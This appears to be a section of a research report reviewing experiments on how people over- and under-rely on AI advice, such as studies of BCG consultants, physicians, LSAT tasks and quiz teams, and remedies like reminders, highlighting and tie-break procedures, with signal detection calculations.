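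The best-known evidence on language models is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked on a business problem that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews and was designed to be too hard for GPT-4. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5 per cent of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0 and 70.6 per cent in the two groups with it. One of these two groups had also received an overview of how to write prompts, but still did worse than the group without AI.

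On work that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12 per cent more tasks and produced work of 40 per cent higher quality, so a general warning would have prevented a large gain. According to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), from Harvard's D3, the study was published in the journal *Organization Science* only in March 2026, long after newer models had replaced GPT-4.

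*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of a later model, ChatGPT-4o, with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. This group scored 73 per cent, and the group with error-free recommendations scored 85 per cent. The trial measured only the harm from wrong advice, and because every physician had taken the training, it can't show whether the training reduced that harm. It does show that considerable harm remained after training.

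### Evidence of undertrust

People also abandon systems that would help them. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) cites the finding of Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, but it isn't universal. Logg and colleagues found that advice from an algorithm influenced people more than advice from a person. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people could overcome their aversion when they were allowed to modify the algorithm's advice.

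Seeing an error helps if it teaches the operator which kind of case to watch for, as it did for the player in section 8 who learned to reject small circles. An operator who responds by using the system less for everything has become less willing to rely on it, but no better at recognizing the cases it gets wrong.

In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model undertrusted it, or at least got less from it than they could have. They scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The scores don't show how often physicians saw a right answer and rejected it, because some may never have asked the model the right question.

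Berger and colleagues measured rejection directly in ten earlier datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and kept their own 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. That gives a *d′* of 0.43 and a *c* of 0.63, so people had some ability to tell good advice from bad but were very reluctant to take either.

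In these datasets, the AI was right in about 62 per cent of the disagreements. People could have matched that by always deferring to it, but they were right in only about 52 per cent. Their skill at spotting the AI's errors didn't make up for their reluctance to defer.

Overconfidence may be one cause of undertrust. In a study by He and colleagues, 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI system that was right two-thirds of the time. After six questions, they guessed how many they had got right. People who guessed too high had switched to the AI's answer in 32 per cent of disagreements and accepted correct advice 27 per cent of the time. For people who guessed correctly, the figures were 53 and 58 per cent.

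Overconfidence probably explains only part of this gap. Rejecting good advice can lower someone's score on the six questions, and a lower score makes them more likely to have overestimated it. The way He and colleagues formed the groups would therefore produce some difference even if confidence had no effect.

### Warnings, highlighting and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured how three remedies affected both errors. Each of 400 participants answered two hard LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. For each task, they gave a first answer, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose advice that was wrong on half of the LSAT questions and ranged from far too low to far too high on the jars.

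One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a sentence reminding them to verify it. A third saw it with red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth saw arguments for an answer but not the answer itself, so they had to work it out. For the jars, the table counts advice as accepted if someone moved their estimate more than halfway towards it, and as wrong if following it would not have improved their estimate. The last two columns come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published rates.

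| Task | Advice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | Plain | 56% | 34% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| LSAT | Reminder | 44% | 29% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| LSAT | Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| LSAT | Hidden answer | 37% | 42% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Jars | Plain | 61% | 20% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars | Reminder | 53% | 26% | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| Jars | Highlighting | 58% | 20% | 0.64 | −0.52 |
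| Jars | Hidden answer | 45% | 55% | 0 | 0.13 |

The reminder was the only remedy that reduced both errors on the LSAT, and the only one that significantly improved the researchers' combined measure (*p* = 0.04). In the jar task, it made people warier but did not change their discrimination.

Even the LSAT result is open to doubt. The same sentence appeared under right and wrong advice, so it could not help people tell them apart. It could help only by making people think harder, yet it added the least time of the three remedies. With two questions per person and several comparisons, chance is a plausible explanation. Bo and colleagues also expect people to learn to ignore a fixed reminder, as they do alarms that are usually false.

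Highlighting and hidden answers mainly made people warier on the LSAT. Hiding the answer had its worst effect on the jars, where people accepted 45 per cent of the advice when it was right and the same share when it was wrong. The missing step was simple arithmetic, but many people seem to have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

Whether wariness helps depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the operator. At the LSAT rates, highlighting leads to more good decisions than plain advice only if the AI is right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements. For hidden answers, the limit is about 70%. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, the AI was right in 62% of disagreements, so highlighting would have led to slightly fewer good decisions than plain advice, and hidden answers to slightly more.

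The choice of measure can also make caution look like discrimination. Bo and colleagues' combined measure divides the share of right advice accepted by the share of wrong advice accepted. For people who saw plain advice about the jars, the same answers give a ratio of 1.07 if any move towards the AI's estimate counts as acceptance, and 1.45 if only an almost complete move counts. Their *d′* changes much less, from 0.30 to 0.39.

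Operators can't easily correct themselves by noticing how sure they feel. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who commit to an answer before seeing the system's can't simply copy it. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, tested this approach, along with showing advice only on request and making people wait for it. These measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. The finding covers only overreliance, and deciding first could well increase undertrust, because people may defend an answer once they have given it. In the hotel review experiment, where everyone decided first, people kept most of their wrong answers. No group saw the advice straight away, so we can't tell how much of this was due to deciding first.

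Experts who decide first can still use advice well. For *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, then saw two AI systems' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and could change their minds. By the researchers' count, teams failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9 per cent of opportunities and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7 per cent. Human players and AI together did better than either alone.

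Undertrust was much more common when one of the two AI systems agreed with the team's wrong answer. Teams then rejected the other system's right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. The confidence scores identified the right answer hardly better than chance in these disagreements. A second system can therefore make an operator's mistake harder to correct.

On other questions, the AI systems could answer for the team without anyone seeing the answer first. Teams could only mute a system for the rest of the game. They muted up to 30 per cent more on subjects where AI systems tended to do badly, such as music and spatial reasoning, so they adjusted their reliance by subject. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their systems on. Teams achieved 79 per cent of the gain available to someone who knew every answer in advance, though they usually muted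 a system later than they should have.

These players had advantages that many operators lack. They knew the subject, cared about winning and soon found out who was right. Their error rate on the questions with advice fell from 28 to 18 per cent over the tournaments.

### Showing people their own mistakes

If overconfident people reject good advice, it might help to show them how often they are wrong. In He and colleagues' experiment, some participants took a tutorial between two sets of six questions. They answered four questions with AI advice and then saw the right answers, with an explanation of why any wrong choice was wrong. Afterwards, they estimated their own scores more accurately. The effect on their use of advice depended on how they had rated themselves before:

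| First self-estimate | Right advice accepted, before and after | Right answers kept against wrong advice, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 24%, then 36% | 29%, then 52% | 46%, then 51% |
| Too low | 68%, then 45% | 72%, then 30% | 73%, then 55% |

People who had overrated themselves seemed to improve on both errors, although the changes didn't meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. People who had underrated themselves got significantly worse on both. He et al. suggest that the tutorial showed the second group how good they were and gave them an illusion of being better than the AI.

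Luck is a simpler explanation. People who scored unusually badly on the first six questions were more likely to land in the "too high" group, and would tend to do better on the next six even without a tutorial. Those who scored unusually well were more likely to land in the other group and would tend to do worse. The before-and-after comparison includes only people who took the tutorial, so it can't separate the tutorial's effect from this drift towards the average. Across both groups combined, the tutorial made no significant difference to reliance or accuracy.

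Some evidence supports using lessons about a system's mistakes to reduce overreliance, but it doesn't show that they correct undertrust. In work by Chiang and others, cited by He and colleagues, a short lesson on how a model's accuracy can vary between kinds of data reduced overreliance on data unlike the model's training examples. Such a lesson at least tells people where to be careful, but to correct undertrust as well, it would have to lead them to accept more of the system's answers on data similar to its training examples.

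### Changing who decides

None of these remedies has reliably helped operators tell right answers from wrong ones when researchers measured both undertrust and automation bias. The reminder helped on one of two tasks. Showing influential words helped slightly with hotel reviews, but Berger and colleagues found no consistent benefit from explanations across 16 comparisons. Highlighting and hidden answers mostly reduced reliance. An organisation can instead arrange the work so that less depends on the operator's judgement of each answer.

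Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. They simulated this procedure using the unaided judgements in their ten datasets. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and it needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

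The gain came mainly from greater willingness to side with the AI. The second person agreed with it in 71 per cent of disagreements where it was right, compared with 34 per cent for people who received advice. But they also agreed with it in 53 per cent of disagreements where it was wrong, compared with 20 per cent. Calculated from these averages, *d′* is almost the same for people with advice (0.43) and the second person (0.48), while *c* falls from 0.63 to −0.31. The method therefore reduced undertrust but increased overreliance. This trade-off helped because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, but it could do harm with a weaker system.

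Sending whole task regions to the system or the operator works differently, because nobody has to decide whether a particular answer looks right. It improves discrimination to the extent that the regions separate good output from bad. None of these experiments tested automatic routing by its effect on both errors, so the support for it comes from calculations like those in section 4 and the few experiments in section 3 that divided the work in advance.

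An organisation could combine the two methods. Take the system that is right 95% of the time in A and 65% in B, and suppose that every person is right 80% of the time, that each question has two possible answers, and that all errors are independent:

| Method | Right overall | Human judgements per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| System decides A, one person decides B | 87.5% | 500 |
| Tie-break method in both regions | 89.6% | 1,320 |
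| System decides A, tie-break method in B | 89.9% | 705 |

Using the regions almost halves the human work without losing accuracy. In practice the tie-break method would gain less than this, because people and AI systems tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. If their errors were independent, the second person in this example would reject a wrong AI answer 80% of the time. In Berger and colleagues' data, the second person did so only 47% of the time.

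### When errors are rare

In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a good system's would be. It was wrong on 30 per cent of the later mammograms and about half of the hotel reviews and LSAT questions. People who meet a wrong answer every few minutes have reason to stay alert, and may check less when errors are rare. A firm therefore can't use the rates in these experiments to predict how often its own operators will miss an error.

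The firm could measure this as described in section 3, by having operators do a random sample of jobs before they see the system's output. But overreliance becomes harder to measure as the system improves. Suppose operators are right 80% of the time, the system is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent. The operator will be right and the system wrong in only 2.4% of jobs, so collecting 50 such cases would take about 2,100 jobs. Collecting 50 cases in which the system is right and the operator wrong would take about 260 jobs.

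A firm that looked only at a few hundred jobs would therefore learn a fair amount about undertrust and almost nothing about automation bias. It could plant known errors to learn more about automation bias, as long as someone removed them before the work went out. It would have to plant them sparingly, because operators who expect planted errors will check more carefully than usual.
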